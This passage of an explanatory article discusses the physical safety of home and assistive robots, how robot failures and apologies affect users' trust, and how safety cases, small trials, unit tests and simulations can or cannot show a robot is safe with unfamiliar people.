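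Most of these protections rely on the robot being able to stop. An industrial arm bolted to the floor can usually lock its joints with mechanical brakes when the power goes off. A two-legged robot has to keep correcting its balance to stay upright, so an emergency switch that cuts its power can make it fall on the person who pressed it.

A 30-kilogram robot whose centre of mass is 0.8 metres above the floor releases about 235 joules as it falls (30 × 9.8 × 0.8). That is about 90 times the 2.6 joules allowed for the pelvis, the highest contact limit on Axelent's list. A person underneath would not absorb all of that energy, and her injuries would depend on which part of the robot hit her. But a robot whose arms never exceed the contact limits could still hurt someone badly by collapsing.

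A legged robot needs a fallback that keeps some power on, such as crouching before its motors switch off. This works only if the battery and the balance controller still work, and those may be the parts that have failed. A robot with a wide wheeled base avoids much of this problem but can't climb stairs.

It is unclear how often legged robots fall on people after losing power. Tsai and colleagues propose tests with water and a padded moving obstacle, but have no results yet. The tests would vary the load and the grip of the floor, and record whether the robot spills, loses its balance or needs help. Videos are weak evidence. For example, in ScienceAlert, the researchers Carl Strathearn and Emilia Sobolewska describe a Unitree H1 humanoid that lurched at an elderly woman behind a crowd barrier at a Chinese festival, and viewers disagreed about whether it had tripped.

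Strathearn and Sobolewska add that in one mode of Unitree's four-legged Go2, a remote operator has to trigger the emergency cut-off. If the operator takes one second to notice a danger and press the button, the reaction time in the worked example rises from 0.1 to 1.1 seconds, and the minimum safe distance rises from 0.77 to almost 2.9 metres. Few kitchens have that much space, so a remote operator's button can only supplement an automatic stop.

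### When the robot has to touch someone

Rules that make a robot keep a minimum distance from people cannot protect someone it has to touch. A feeding robot that stayed 77 centimetres from its user could not feed her. The rule can still protect someone else standing beside the arm, such as the user's daughter, if the software can tell her apart from the user.

A robot can avoid some contact by holding still and letting the person come to it. For example, a robot offering a mug can stop at a comfortable distance and let the person reach for the handle. This does not help users who cannot lean forward to take food from the robot.

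For that person, limiting the arm's energy is more useful than limiting its distance. Zanella and colleagues argue for monitoring energy because contact is sometimes intended, and a robot can adjust its energy while it is touching someone. But the calculation has to account for whether the user's head can move. The light arm in the earlier example could approach a free head at 0.35 metres a second and stay within 0.11 joules. If her head is against a firm headrest and cannot move back, μ becomes the arm's full 3 kilograms and the maximum speed falls to 0.27 metres a second. For the 30-kilogram robot, it falls to 0.09 metres a second.

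The shape of the tool matters too. If a fork presses with 5 newtons and its prong tips have a total area of 2 square millimetres, the pressure is 250 newtons per square centimetre. That is above the limit of 205 in IFA's example for the back of the hand, and lips and gums are more delicate. IFA's limits are for blunt or moderately sharp objects, so they may be too high for a fork. A soft spoon would spread the same force over a larger area, but it would not pick up a piece of melon.

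## What do robot failures do to users' trust?

A robot can stay within every force limit and still spill coffee on the woman it is serving. The next time it brings her a mug, she has to decide whether to watch the gripper, grab the mug early or refuse it. Her decision depends on how much she trusts the robot, which may be more or less than its abilities justify.

Users have calibrated trust when they rely on a machine as much as its abilities in that situation justify. Overtrust means relying on it more than that, and undertrust means relying on it less. An overtrusting user checks too little, like a driver who looks at a phone because the car usually steers well. An undertrusting user may step in when the robot needs no help, which can be dangerous. For example, if a robot's gripper opens at a light pull, a nervous user who grabs the mug it is holding too early can spill the drink.

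People may also abandon a device that would have helped them, for example by giving up on a feeding robot after one bad bite. Pagliarani and colleagues point out that low expectations sustain themselves, because someone who avoids a robot never finds out what it can do. People can also refuse a robot's help for reasons other than undertrust. People who steered assistive arms felt less in control when the software took over, even though it had the right goal, so someone who trusts the software completely may still prefer to steer by hand.

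### One robot, two jobs

Suppose a robot fetches dry things such as books and phones 45 times a week, and brings the right one 98% of the time. It also hands over five hot mugs a week, but only 80% of those handovers go well. Overall, it succeeds 96.2% of the time. The table compares its failures at each task with the number its owner would expect if she applied the overall rate to both.

| Job | Times a week | Actual failures a week | Failures she expects |
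|---|---|---|---|
| Fetching dry things | 45 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| Handing over hot mugs | 5 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

Her overall figure is exactly right but misleads her about both jobs. She expects a bad handover about once every five weeks but gets one every week, and she expects almost twice as many fetching errors as the robot makes.

If watching the robot fetch a book takes her ten seconds and getting the wrong book wastes two minutes, a 2% error rate wastes an average of 2.4 seconds per trip, so she shouldn't watch it fetch books. She should watch it hand over every mug, because one in five handovers goes wrong and a scald is much worse than losing ten seconds.

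A scald could then lead her to make the opposite mistake. If she judges the whole robot by its handovers, she will expect nine fetching errors a week and may switch it off. She would then lose about 44 useful errands a week because of a fault in the handovers, which are a different job.

A user's trust lacks specificity, a term Pagliarani and colleagues borrow from earlier research on automation, when it does not vary with the particular job the robot is doing. Trust can also lack resolution, meaning it barely responds to differences in the robot's ability. For example, a user whose trust lacks resolution would trust a robot equally whether it grasped objects successfully 60% or 90% of the time.

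People's trust in a robot may depend partly on which task it failed at. In *Effects of Task-Dependent Robot Errors on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2019), participants tended to trust a robot more if it had previously failed at an unrelated task than if it had failed at a related one. But the study had only nine participants, and its summary describes the support for this idea as timid.

### Following a robot through smoke

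The best-known experiment on overtrust took place in a building filled with artificial smoke. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), a robot led each of 26 participants to a room, guiding half of them badly. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, which sometimes went into the wrong room and circled twice before finding the right one, according to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016).

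The participants then completed a survey and read an article behind a closed door while the researchers filled the hallway with smoke and set off an alarm. When the participants opened the door, the robot was pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. All 26 followed the robot rather than leaving through the doorway they had come in by, which had exit signs.

The experiment was small, but if 13 out of 13 people follow a robot that has just guided them badly, the true proportion who would do so is probably at least 79% (the lower limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval).

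Following the robot may have been reasonable, though. People in real fires sometimes ignore a nearby exit in favour of a familiar one, and a machine labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" might well lead them to a better one. A follow-up test is stronger evidence of overtrust. The robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in.

The participants may also have followed the robot for reasons that had little to do with trust. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the researchers considered whether people had realised they were in no real danger, wanted to be polite, or thought they had to follow the robot to complete the experiment. They also suggested that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure.

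Other experiments found that people do take a robot's mistakes into account. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute, people in computer simulations without a realistic emergency did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. In a later experiment by members of the same team, a robot guided people through a simulated maze against the clock, and people were less willing to follow it if it had been slow or had failed. Even in the experiment with smoke, some participants stopped following the robot when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself. A mistake may therefore affect people's behaviour more when it happens during the job they need the robot for.

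### Orange juice for the plant

A robot's mistakes can lower people's opinion of it without changing what they do. Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (*Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, 2015) had people visit a home where a companion robot behaved either correctly or erratically. The robot asked the 40 visitors to pour orange juice into a plant pot, throw away unopened letters and log into a password-protected laptop (Cision, *With robot helpers entering our homes in the not-too-distant future*).

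The visitors rated the faulty robot as less reliable and less trustworthy, but its faults had little effect on whether they did what it asked. That depended more on the request, particularly on whether they could undo the action. Cision reports that almost 90% followed the robot's instructions, but only 27 of the 40 (68%) poured the juice, so the figure cannot apply to every request.

Pagliarani and colleagues interpret this as people relying on a robot despite noticing its faults. That is plausible, but the visitors were guests in a house run by researchers and could reasonably assume that nobody would let them do serious damage. People might refuse if they were in their own homes and the letters were theirs.

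People outside a laboratory also vary in how readily they comply with a robot. Harvard SEAS's *automaton we trust* describes a field test in which Serena Booth's robot asked people to let it into a Harvard student residence. People who were alone let it in 19% of the time, and groups let it in 71% of the time. Booth suggests that people feel safer around a robot when they are together. Each member of a group might also assume that somebody else would object if there were a problem. Parents could make the same mistake with a household robot if each assumed that the other had checked what it was carrying to the baby's room.

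### What people say and what they do

These experiments measured different things: what people think of a robot (questionnaires), whether they do what it asks (compliance), and what they leave to it without checking (reliance). Someone can comply with a robot she distrusts, or rely on a feeding robot because she cannot eat without it.

Flook, Shrinah and colleagues, in *On the Impact of Different Types of Errors on Trust*, show that the effect of robot mistakes on trust can depend on how trust is measured. In their first study, 100 people assembled a large toy with instructions from a robot. For most of them, the robot either knocked parts off the table or gave a wrong instruction. People who saw a mistake reported less trust than people who did not (p = 0.03). If one person were picked at random from each group, the person who saw no mistake would have given the higher rating about 63% of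 the time. But the two groups were about equally willing to work with the robot again at home, in an office, in a factory or as a carer for a relative.

The second study measured trust by physical distance. Sixty people walked towards a humanoid robot called Pepper and stopped when they no longer wanted to go closer. They stopped nearer to it if they had seen it knock over a pile of objects than if they had seen no mistake. The mistake may have increased their trust, but they might also have been curious or found a clumsy robot less intimidating.

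Flook and colleagues also note that a participant answering a trust questionnaire may be rating the researcher who programmed the robot, whom she trusts not to let it hurt her. The same weakness applies to the higher trust ratings people gave adaptive partners, such as an agent in a cooking game.

Pagliarani and colleagues recommend asking people to estimate what a robot can do and comparing their answers with its measured performance. This comparison would show that the woman with the two-job robot is 16 percentage points too optimistic about hot mugs and 2 points too pessimistic about fetching, errors that a high trust score could hide. The researchers would also record how often people intervene, avoid the robot needlessly or pull away from it.

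### A friendlier robot, or a more helpful one?

A robot's appearance and manner, as well as its failures, can affect users' trust. Pagliarani and colleagues cite meta-analyses in which trust in robots increasingly depended on qualities such as form, personality and resemblance to people, and less on measured performance. In one caregiving study they cite, a single brief encounter with a soft gripper raised people's trust in robots.

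In Heron and Lau's puzzle experiment, which seems to fit this pattern, people put more trust in the more encouraging version of a robot. In the main analysis of 24 people, that version scored 67 out of 100 on a questionnaire about how the interaction felt, while the version that mostly waited for questions scored 39. On a second questionnaire, about how well the robot performed, the scores were 77 and 59. Overall accuracy did not reliably differ between the two versions (66% and 60%).

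The extra trust may have been partly justified, though. In one task, people had to identify a suspect among 24 by asking the robot yes-or-no questions. Nine of 14 people succeeded with the encouraging robot, compared with three of 10 with the other, but with groups this small the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10). Researchers who coded the conversations also judged the encouraging robot's guidance helpful in 84% of exchanges, compared with 68% for the other. The robots therefore differed in helpfulness as well as friendliness, and the experiment cannot show how much each contributed to the extra trust.

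The robot in this experiment worked without a hidden operator, and its frequent speech recognition failures were real. In five of 29 sessions, it failed in more than 60% of exchanges, and Heron and Lau left those sessions out of their main analysis. When they included those sessions, the encouraging robot's advantage fell to about 7 points on each questionnaire, and the uncertainty ranges included zero. Leaving the sessions out could have exaggerated the effect, because the robot's manner may have influenced how well the conversation went.

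The encouraging robot kept offering help even when it could not understand the person. Heron and Lau suggest that these offers may have made the conversation more tiring without repairing it. At home, a robot that misheard "stop" and responded with encouragement would be worse than one that silently stopped.

### An apology from a robot dog

Trust repair is an attempt to restore trust after a failure. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025) tested one method with 30 people at Virginia Tech, using a four-legged robot with an arm, a screen and a speaker. The robot delivered foam bricks for a small wall in one task and counted the bricks left in a storage area in the other.

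The robot followed the same script in both tasks. It succeeded and showed a happy face, then failed, showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. Participants repeatedly filled in a 14-item questionnaire about how much of the time the robot would be reliable, friendly, predictable and so on.

Their average trust score was 65.3 out of 100 before they had seen the robot work. In the delivery task, it rose to 76.5 after the success and fell to 57.0 after the failure. The apology brought it back to 65.6, which recovered 44% of the loss:

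(65.6 − 57.0) / (76.5 − 57.0) = 8.6 / 19.5 ≈ 0.44

In the counting task, trust fell from 74.2 to 54.1, then rose to 61.8, recovering 38% of the loss. Both recoveries lasted through a short pause for reflection, but the study did not follow participants in the following days.

The apology improved people's ratings of the robot's warmth more than its competence. After the robot failed a delivery and apologized, warmth scores rose to the high 70s, above where they had started. Competence scores had fallen to the low 50s and recovered only to the low 60s.

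It is hard to tell how much of the recovery the apology caused, because every participant received one. Some people might have become less annoyed after a minute of silence, or guessed that the researchers wanted to see an improvement. The participants were also university students handling foam bricks, so a failure had almost no consequences for them.

Their reactions varied too. Naderi and colleagues looked separately at the five participants with the most negative attitudes to robots and found that the apology after the delivery failure lowered their trust further. Some of them said that, on a building site, they would rather have immediate action than an apology. Five people are too few to establish a pattern, but their complaint seems reasonable, because an apology alone doesn't fix the problem.

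### Words and better performance

An apology, an explanation and a promise give the user different information. If a robot spills a user's coffee while handing it to her and says "I'm sorry", she learns at most that it detected a mistake. If it explains that it mistook her touch for a firm grip, she also learns when the same thing might happen again. If it promises to hold on longer, she can check at the next handover whether it does. A denial, such as insisting that the gripper worked normally, could mislead her.

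These differences may matter less once a robot has failed several times. Safety+Health's *‘Three strikes’* describes a University of Michigan experiment in which 240 people each worked with a robot that made mistakes at set points and then tried to regain their trust with apologies, explanations, denials or promises. None of these worked after three mistakes, though some may still work better than others after a first mistake.

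Participants in Naderi and colleagues' study also became less forgiving after a second failure. After the first, 27 participants (90%) were willing to give the robot another chance at a similar task, but after the second only 19 (63%) were. Some of those who had become unwilling said that two errors in two simple tasks meant the robot was not reliable enough. Earlier research cited by Flook and colleagues found that several small errors damaged trust more than one serious error.

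In Flook and colleagues' toy-building study, the robot acknowledged its mistake and gave instructions for correcting it to 28 people, while the experimenter did this for another 38. The two groups did not differ reliably in their trust or in their willingness to work with the robot again, but they were small, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

Better performance seems more likely to restore trust, because it is evidence of what the robot can do. In Naderi and colleagues' study, trust rose from 65.2 at the end of the delivery task to 74.2 after the robot's next success, although that success was in the other task. Flook and colleagues cite studies in which a robot seemed more intelligent after it tried to correct a mistake, but only when the second attempt was free of errors. If a robot drops a towel, apologises and drops it again, users probably trust it even less.

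How much should one failure change someone's mind? A simple estimate, known as Laplace's rule of succession, is:

estimated chance of success = (successes + 1) / (attempts + 2)

The estimate falls from 2/3 (67%) after one success to 2/4 (50%) after one success and one failure. This 17-point drop is close to the 19.5-point drop in trust in the delivery task. The two scales are not equivalent, because the trust questionnaire also covered qualities such as friendliness, but the comparison suggests that the participants did not overreact.

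An apology adds neither a success nor a failure, so by this rule the estimate should stay at 50%. Two more successful deliveries would bring it back to 67%. An owner who has seen 30 good handovers should react less to a single failure, because her estimate falls only from 97% to 94%. She may still have good reason to stop accepting hot drinks from the robot, since a 6% chance of a scald is high.

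### Trust the robot has not earned

Trust repair can make people less safe if they forgive a robot and stop watching its gripper. A manufacturer can program the same apology into a robot that hands over mugs well and one that does it badly. If people forgive both equally, the apology makes it harder for them to tell the robots apart. In Naderi and colleagues' study, participants rated the robot as more competent after the apology, although it had done nothing since the failure to demonstrate competence.

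Manufacturers also have a commercial reason to want users to forgive robots' failures easily. Pagliarani and colleagues observe that companies advertise home robots with expressive faces, soft surfaces and selected videos, which build trust before anyone has seen what the robots can do. A sad face after a spill could also build trust without showing what the robot can do.

Defenders of trust repair can reply that it should aim to make users' expectations accurate, even if that lowers their trust. Suppose the robot with two jobs spills coffee and says, "I felt a pull and let go. I can't tell whether you are holding the mug." Its owner should lower her estimate of its success with hot mugs from 96% towards 80%, and keep or slightly raise her estimate for fetching. The explanation has made her trust more accurate, but the repair might look like a failure on a questionnaire about the robot as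 a whole.

This reply sets a convincing goal for designers, but the studies described here provide little evidence that trust repair achieves it. Naderi and colleagues counted a return towards the earlier trust score as recovery, but did not compare that score with the robot's actual success rate. In an experiment designed to test calibration, the explanation would ideally raise people's trust in a reliable robot and lower their trust in an unreliable one.

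Raising trust is sometimes the right aim. If the woman has stopped using a robot that fetches correctly 98% of the time, a demonstration that persuades her to use it again is useful and honest. Pagliarani and colleagues recommend demonstrating a robot's abilities to people who trust it too little, and showing people who trust it too much when it may fail. They also propose structured first sessions in which users experience the robot's limits before they use it unsupervised. For example, the woman could practise with a mug of cold water until she has seen the gripper open too early, so that she doesn't discover the problem with coffee and lose more trust in the robot.

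### When nobody scripts the failure

In a scripted experiment, the researchers know when the robot will fail, so its apology always comes at the right moment. A robot at home has to detect its own mistake before it can apologise, and some of the most dangerous mistakes are hard to detect. For example, a robot that mistakes a pull for a firm grip may record the handover as a success, so it would neither apologise nor be more careful next time.

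Apologising when nothing has gone wrong would also cause problems. If a robot apologised whenever its owner frowned, she would soon learn to ignore its apologies, even when it had left a pan on the stove.

A hidden operator can also make a robot seem more capable than its software. A person steered the evacuation robot in circles but also kept it from bumping into walls or getting stuck, so participants may have thought the robot was competent despite its odd behaviour. The operator in Flook and colleagues' toy-building study did less, mainly pressing a key when the participant had finished a step. This avoided the speech problems that ruined five of Heron and Lau's sessions.

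The sessions were also short. People in the toy-building study spent just over five minutes with the robot on average, Heron and Lau's sessions took about half an hour, and Naderi and colleagues' lasted up to two hours. Pagliarani and colleagues warn that such encounters are strongly affected by first impressions and by novelty, which wears off over weeks. They are most concerned about a user who has stopped paying attention after many uneventful handovers. An experiment in which people meet a robot, see it fail and rate it on the same afternoon cannot show how such a user would react.

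## What evidence would show that a robot is safe with people it has never met?

A manufacturer must decide whether to sell a robot without first spending years observing how it and its owners interact. Engineers call the work of justifying this decision "assurance". It usually produces a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

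Other industries have used safety cases for decades. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) notes that the US Food and Drug Administration asks infusion pump makers for safety cases, and that international standards recommend them for road vehicles and railway electronics.

Engineers often draw a safety case as a tree, using Goal Structuring Notation. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) lists the notation's six elements. Goals are the claims, strategies explain how a large claim divides into smaller ones, and solutions are the evidence at the bottom of the tree. Context specifies how to read a claim, assumptions state what must be true for it to hold, and justifications explain why a step in the argument is acceptable.

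### A safety case for a robot that carries drinks

Suppose a company wants to sell a wheeled robot that brings people hot drinks at home. It could claim that the robot is acceptably safe when it carries a cup across a level floor and hands it to an adult who can hold it in one hand, in a home without young children. This is more useful than claiming that the robot is simply "safe", which nobody could test. The conditions are part of the claim, so a test with empty cups or in a warehouse does little to support it.

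The University of York's safety assurance method for autonomous systems splits the claim that a robot is safe into two parts (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, 2026). The company has to show that the robot is safe under the stated conditions, and that it stays safe if those conditions no longer hold, for example when a grandchild runs in. A simplified safety case might look like this, with the claim that depends most on unfamiliar people in bold.

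| Claim | Possible evidence | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The limits on speed, force and tilt are low enough to prevent injury | Impact measurements, spill tests with full cups | The limits suit frail people too |
| No other software can override those limits | Design review, deliberate faults | The brakes and sensors work |
| **The robot lets go of a cup only when the person has hold of it, even if it has never met them** | Trials with strangers, tests of odd behaviour | People in the tests behave like owners and guests |
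| If the conditions stop holding, the robot detects this and puts the drink somewhere safe | Tests with blocked paths and child-sized dummies | It can recognise a child in time |

Engineers can test a robot's speed limits and brakes with instruments, no matter who will live with it. But to show that the robot is safe with people it has never met, they need evidence about people who don't appear in any of their data.

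The word "acceptably" is also a problem. Hawkins and colleagues assume a definition of it, and warn that the people who judge whether a risk is acceptable are often not the ones who bear it. For example, a visitor scalded by the robot would have had no say in the company's decision to sell it.

UL 4600, the best-known standard built around a safety case, doesn't give companies the answer either. It covers autonomous vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). But UL explains that the standard sets no pass mark and no acceptable level of risk. Two companies could therefore both follow it and sell robots that differ greatly in safety.

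A safety case can also mislead the people who write it. The 2018 paper on practitioners lists confirmation bias among the common criticisms, and *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) adds that engineers sometimes write the argument to document decisions they have already made. A company that has ordered parts for 10,000 robots has a strong incentive to accept weak evidence about handovers. It would help to have an outside reviewer try to find a stranger with whom the robot fails.

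Recent safety work covers systems similar to household robots, but not quite this case. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) analyses the hazards of a robot that supports patients during breast X-rays, but that is a planned procedure in a clinic. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) builds a partial safety case for driving software that follows instructions in ordinary language. It argues separately that the software rejects instructions it should not follow and accepts adequate ones. A robot that serves drinks would need both arguments, since someone will eventually give it an unsafe instruction, such as taking coffee to a baby.

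### Thirty homes without an accident

Suppose the company tries the robot in 30 homes, as many as Figure rented to test Helix 2.5, and nobody gets hurt. If p is the share of all homes in which the robot would hurt someone during such a trial, the chance of 30 homes without an accident is (1 − p)³⁰. This chance falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%

The 95% upper bound on the share of homes with harm is therefore still about 10%. The robot may be much safer than that, but the trial cannot show it. When no harm occurs, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of homes. The company would need about 300 homes without harm to bring it down to 1%, and about 3,000 to reach 0.1%.

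This bound applies only to the length of the trial. Suppose a robot would hurt someone in half of all homes within a year, at a steady rate. Testing it in thirty homes for one week would add up to about 0.58 years of use and cause 0.4 accidents on average. About two in three such trials would end with nobody hurt.

### How 3,000 trials shrink to 275

Suppose the company runs 3,000 handovers by having 30 people each take 100 cups from the robot at home. The hundredth trial with one person adds less information than a first trial with somebody else. If the robot misjudges a woman's grip once because she holds cups lightly, for example, it will probably do so again.

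Statisticians measure this with the within-person correlation, ρ. Suppose the robot fails in 20% of handovers overall and ρ is 0.1. After it has failed once with a particular person, the chance that another handover with her fails is 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 28%. That is a modest difference between people, but it has a large effect on the value of the trials:

effective number = total trials / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) = 3,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.1) ≈ 275

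Here m is the number of trials per person. The 3,000 trials provide about as much information about the average failure rate as 275 independent trials would. If none of them failed, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 1.1% rather than 0.1%. This conversion is rough because the company would have to assume a value for ρ, which can't be estimated from trials without failures.

More trials with the same 30 people would hardly help, because the effective number of trials can't exceed 30/0.1 = 300, however many cups each person takes. Spreading the same 3,000 trials over 300 people, with ten each, would raise the effective number to about 1,580.

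Both calculations assume that the volunteers are a random sample of the people who will meet the robot, but volunteers tend to resemble one another. People who answer an advertisement for a robot trial are probably healthier and more at ease with technology than the people who would benefit most from a robot that fetches drinks. The 11 people who tested new joystick controls for an assistive arm were all non-disabled and under 29.

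A larger sample does not correct this bias. Suppose the robot drops a cup in 0.1% of handovers with most people and 5% with people who have a tremor, who make up a tenth of its users. Its average drop rate is about 0.6%, but a trial that recruits nobody with a tremor will produce an estimate near 0.1%, with a margin of error that shrinks the longer the trial runs. The company would have to recruit people with tremors deliberately and count their results separately. If it recruited 30 and saw no accidents, the upper bound on the accident rate for that group would again be about 10%.

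### Tests with odd partners

Since no practical trial will include every kind of stranger, engineers can act out odd behaviour themselves. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) borrowed the unit test from software engineering, where a programmer writes down an awkward input and the correct output, then checks that the program produces it. They had first tried pairing their agents with people, but people differed so much that the results were uninformative without huge samples.

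The tests are set in the cooking game Overcooked. Some put the agent in an unusual situation, such as holding an object it has no use for, which it should put down. Others give it an awkward partner. For example, if the agent is blocking a partner who is determined to deliver a soup, it should move. A third group requires the agent to remember what its partner has been doing. If the partner has stood still for a while, like a player who has left the keyboard, the agent should take over the partner's jobs.

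Knott and colleagues kept only situations where the right response was obvious. They made several versions of each, with the cooks and objects in slightly different places, because a trained agent that passes a test may fail it when somebody moves a plate.

None of the trained agents scored above 65%. A hand-designed planner scored 86% on the tests with unusual situations and 95% on those with awkward partners, so high scores were possible. It also passed 75% of the memory tests, although it had almost no memory. This suggests that those tests are a poor measure of whether an agent remembers its partner, because it could pass many of them through generally sensible behaviour. The trained agents date from 2021, and newer ones might well do better.

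Agents could improve on the tests without raising their average score, which is the more useful finding for a company choosing between two robots. When Knott and colleagues started training games from positions recorded in games between people, the agents did better in nearly every group of tests, but their average score with simulated partners stayed the same or fell, depending on which kind of partner they had trained with. A company that looked only at average scores might have rejected the agents that coped better with surprises.

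Engineers could test the drinks robot in a similar way, using a mechanical hand and cold water. The tests could simulate a person who touches the cup only to turn it, one who takes it and immediately pushes it back, one who reaches with both hands, and one who nods off with an arm outstretched. In the first and last cases, the robot should clearly keep hold of the cup. Engineers could then repeat each test with slightly different lighting and cup positions.

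Even a perfect score would show only that the robot handles the unusual situations somebody thought to test. Knott and colleagues therefore regard a test suite as never finished, and recommend watching the agents play and adding a test for each new kind of failure. They left out situations with no obvious right answer, which may be common at home, for example when a man takes hold of the cup but is looking at the television.

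### Letting a computer look for trouble

Software can search for difficult situations faster than engineers can think of them. Suppose ten features describe a handover, such as the person's reach, the lighting and the fullness of the cup, and each has four values. That gives 4¹⁰ combinations, or just over a million. Testing them all with a real robot, at a minute each, would take about two years running nonstop. A simulator can test far more in the same time, including cases too dangerous to try on anyone.

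One approach is to train a simulated partner to make the robot fail. Knott and colleagues explain that this works badly for cooperation because, in the cooking game Overcooked, the partner could block the soup delivery point and no agent could score. If the researchers restricted the partner enough to prevent this, it might no longer behave like a person.

This objection is weaker for safety limits. A rule that keeps a robot far enough from people to stop in time should hold whatever a person does, as long as they walk no faster than the rule assumes, so a simulated person who tries everything to get hit is a fair test of it. For the claim about letting go of cups, the search has to be limited to things people really do. It should also discard cases no robot could have handled, such as a person slapping the cup out of the gripper.

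Tsai and colleagues propose another approach, which uses pairs of tests that are identical except for one detail that matters for safety. In their example of the dirty cloth, the final scene stays the same, but the robot has either checked that the cloth is clean, been interrupted while rinsing it, or only recorded it as clean. A robot that behaves identically in all three cases is ignoring that detail. The drinks robot could be tested with two people who make the same movement, one gripping the cup and the other only steadying it. If the robot lets go for both, the claim in bold is false.

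Instead of testing, engineers can also use formal verification, in which they prove that a model of the robot always has some property or calculate how likely it is to succeed. *The Growing Need for Assistive Robots* (Stefanakos, 2026) describes a York system that uses this method for a robot moving around a home. The system treats the home as a network of places and paths, and gives each path a probability that the robot can travel along it. If a short route through the kitchen has a 90% chance of success and two stretches of hallway have 98% each, the longer route is better, at 0.98 × 0.98 = 96%. But the 98% is an estimate. If it doesn't account for children playing in the hallway, the result will be wrong even though the calculation is correct.

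### Do the simulated people resemble real ones?

Simulator results are only as reliable as the simulated people are realistic. One check is to compare their behaviour with recordings of real people on many measures, as Simmons and colleagues did in their spacecraft game. Matching averages is not enough, because accidents may happen when somebody is unusually slow. A simulated person with the right average reaction time but no lapses in attention would make the robot look safer than it is. To include such lapses, the simulated partners in the game draw each reaction time from a skewed distribution with occasional long delays.

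The recordings used for the check should also come from people whose data was not used to build the simulation, and ideally from a different population. If engineers build a simulated person from the movements of some students and check it against the movements of other students, they learn little about how well it represents an 85-year-old.

A stricter check compares the simulator's results with results from real people. Simmons and colleagues plan to rank several agents by their scores with simulated partners, then see whether human players produce the same ranking. This would be valuable because researchers routinely use the simulated ranking in place of the human one. But a correct ranking is not enough to show that a robot is safe. Suppose one robot spills 2% of drinks in simulation and another spills 4%, but with real people they spill 10% and 20%. The simulator has ranked them correctly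 but underestimated both risks by a factor of five.

Engineers can also use real failures to test the simulator. Each time the robot spills a drink in a trial with a real person, they can check whether their simulated people ever do what that person did. If they never do, running more simulated handovers would not reveal the problem, because the simulator lacks that behaviour.

### From cold water to hot coffee

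A company can limit the danger of testing a robot with real people by running trials in stages. The robot might first give cups of cold water to a mechanical hand, then to volunteers with an engineer beside them. It could move on to warm drinks in a few supervised homes, and only after that to hot drinks without supervision. The company should write down in advance which results would stop the trial, because a team eager to reach the next stage can excuse almost any single spill.

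Testing with cold water also gives the company useful data sooner, because spills are far more common than burns. If 20 of 1,000 handovers end in a spill, the true rate is probably between 1.2% and 3.1%, assuming the handovers are independent. But people may handle cold water more casually than hot coffee, so the rate could change at the next stage. An engineer who stands nearby can also hide failures by stepping in or by making people more careful.

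Some dangers will appear only after release. Suppose a robot would hurt someone in one home in 1,000 each year. A year-long trial in 300 homes would have a 74% chance of recording no injuries. If the company then sold 10,000 robots, it could expect about ten injuries in the first year. Owners and their visitors are then part of the test, whether they know it or not, which is a strong reason to collect reports of accidents and near misses and act on them quickly.

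Hawkins and colleagues suggest comparing the list of situations that the developers considered with data from systems in use. A report that a guest was scalded while taking a cup with two hands should lead to a new entry on the list, a new unit test and possibly a narrower claim. Companies use safety performance indicators to check whether the claims in a safety case still hold. According to UL, the 2023 edition of UL 4600 defines one kind of these indicators more precisely. For the drinks robot, one indicator might be the number of cups that move suddenly just after the gripper opens, which the robot could record without waiting for anybody to complain.

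### The robot a month later

The discussion so far applies to robots that have not changed since the company tested them. Learning from an owner or receiving new software changes a robot, and the SACE guidance covers only work before release. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) extends York's related guidance on machine learning to software that learns from rewards, but a company still has to decide how much a robot may keep learning in the home.

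The safest arrangement is to put fixed limits around the part that learns. In the York home system, software predicts where a person will walk, mainly so that the robot can avoid delays. If the prediction is wrong, the robot's sensors and separate safety mechanisms still have to prevent a collision. The team tested this with a wheeled robot in a home-like setting. When no route seemed safe enough, the robot asked the person to move or waited. Stefanakos reports that it operated safely both when people moved as predicted and when they did not, but gives no figures. If the predictor changed, a company would not have to collect its evidence about collisions again, provided the safety mechanisms were separate from the predictor. Tsai and colleagues likewise assume that the rest of the software cannot bypass the safety mechanism, and a company would have to prove this for its own robot.

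Fixed limits on speed and force cannot cover everything, because they don't determine when a person has hold of a cup. For that, a company could let the robot adapt within a set range. For example, the robot could learn how hard its owner usually pulls, but the pull that opens the gripper would have to stay between 3 and 8 newtons. Engineers can test both ends of that range before release. This works well for one or two settings. With ten, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of extremes, and the most dangerous combination might lie between the extremes. A neural network has millions of adjustable numbers, and nobody could choose a sensible range for each.

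Bounds also do not protect guests from habits the robot has learned from its owner, so the robot should return to its original settings whenever it cannot reliably identify the person taking the cup.

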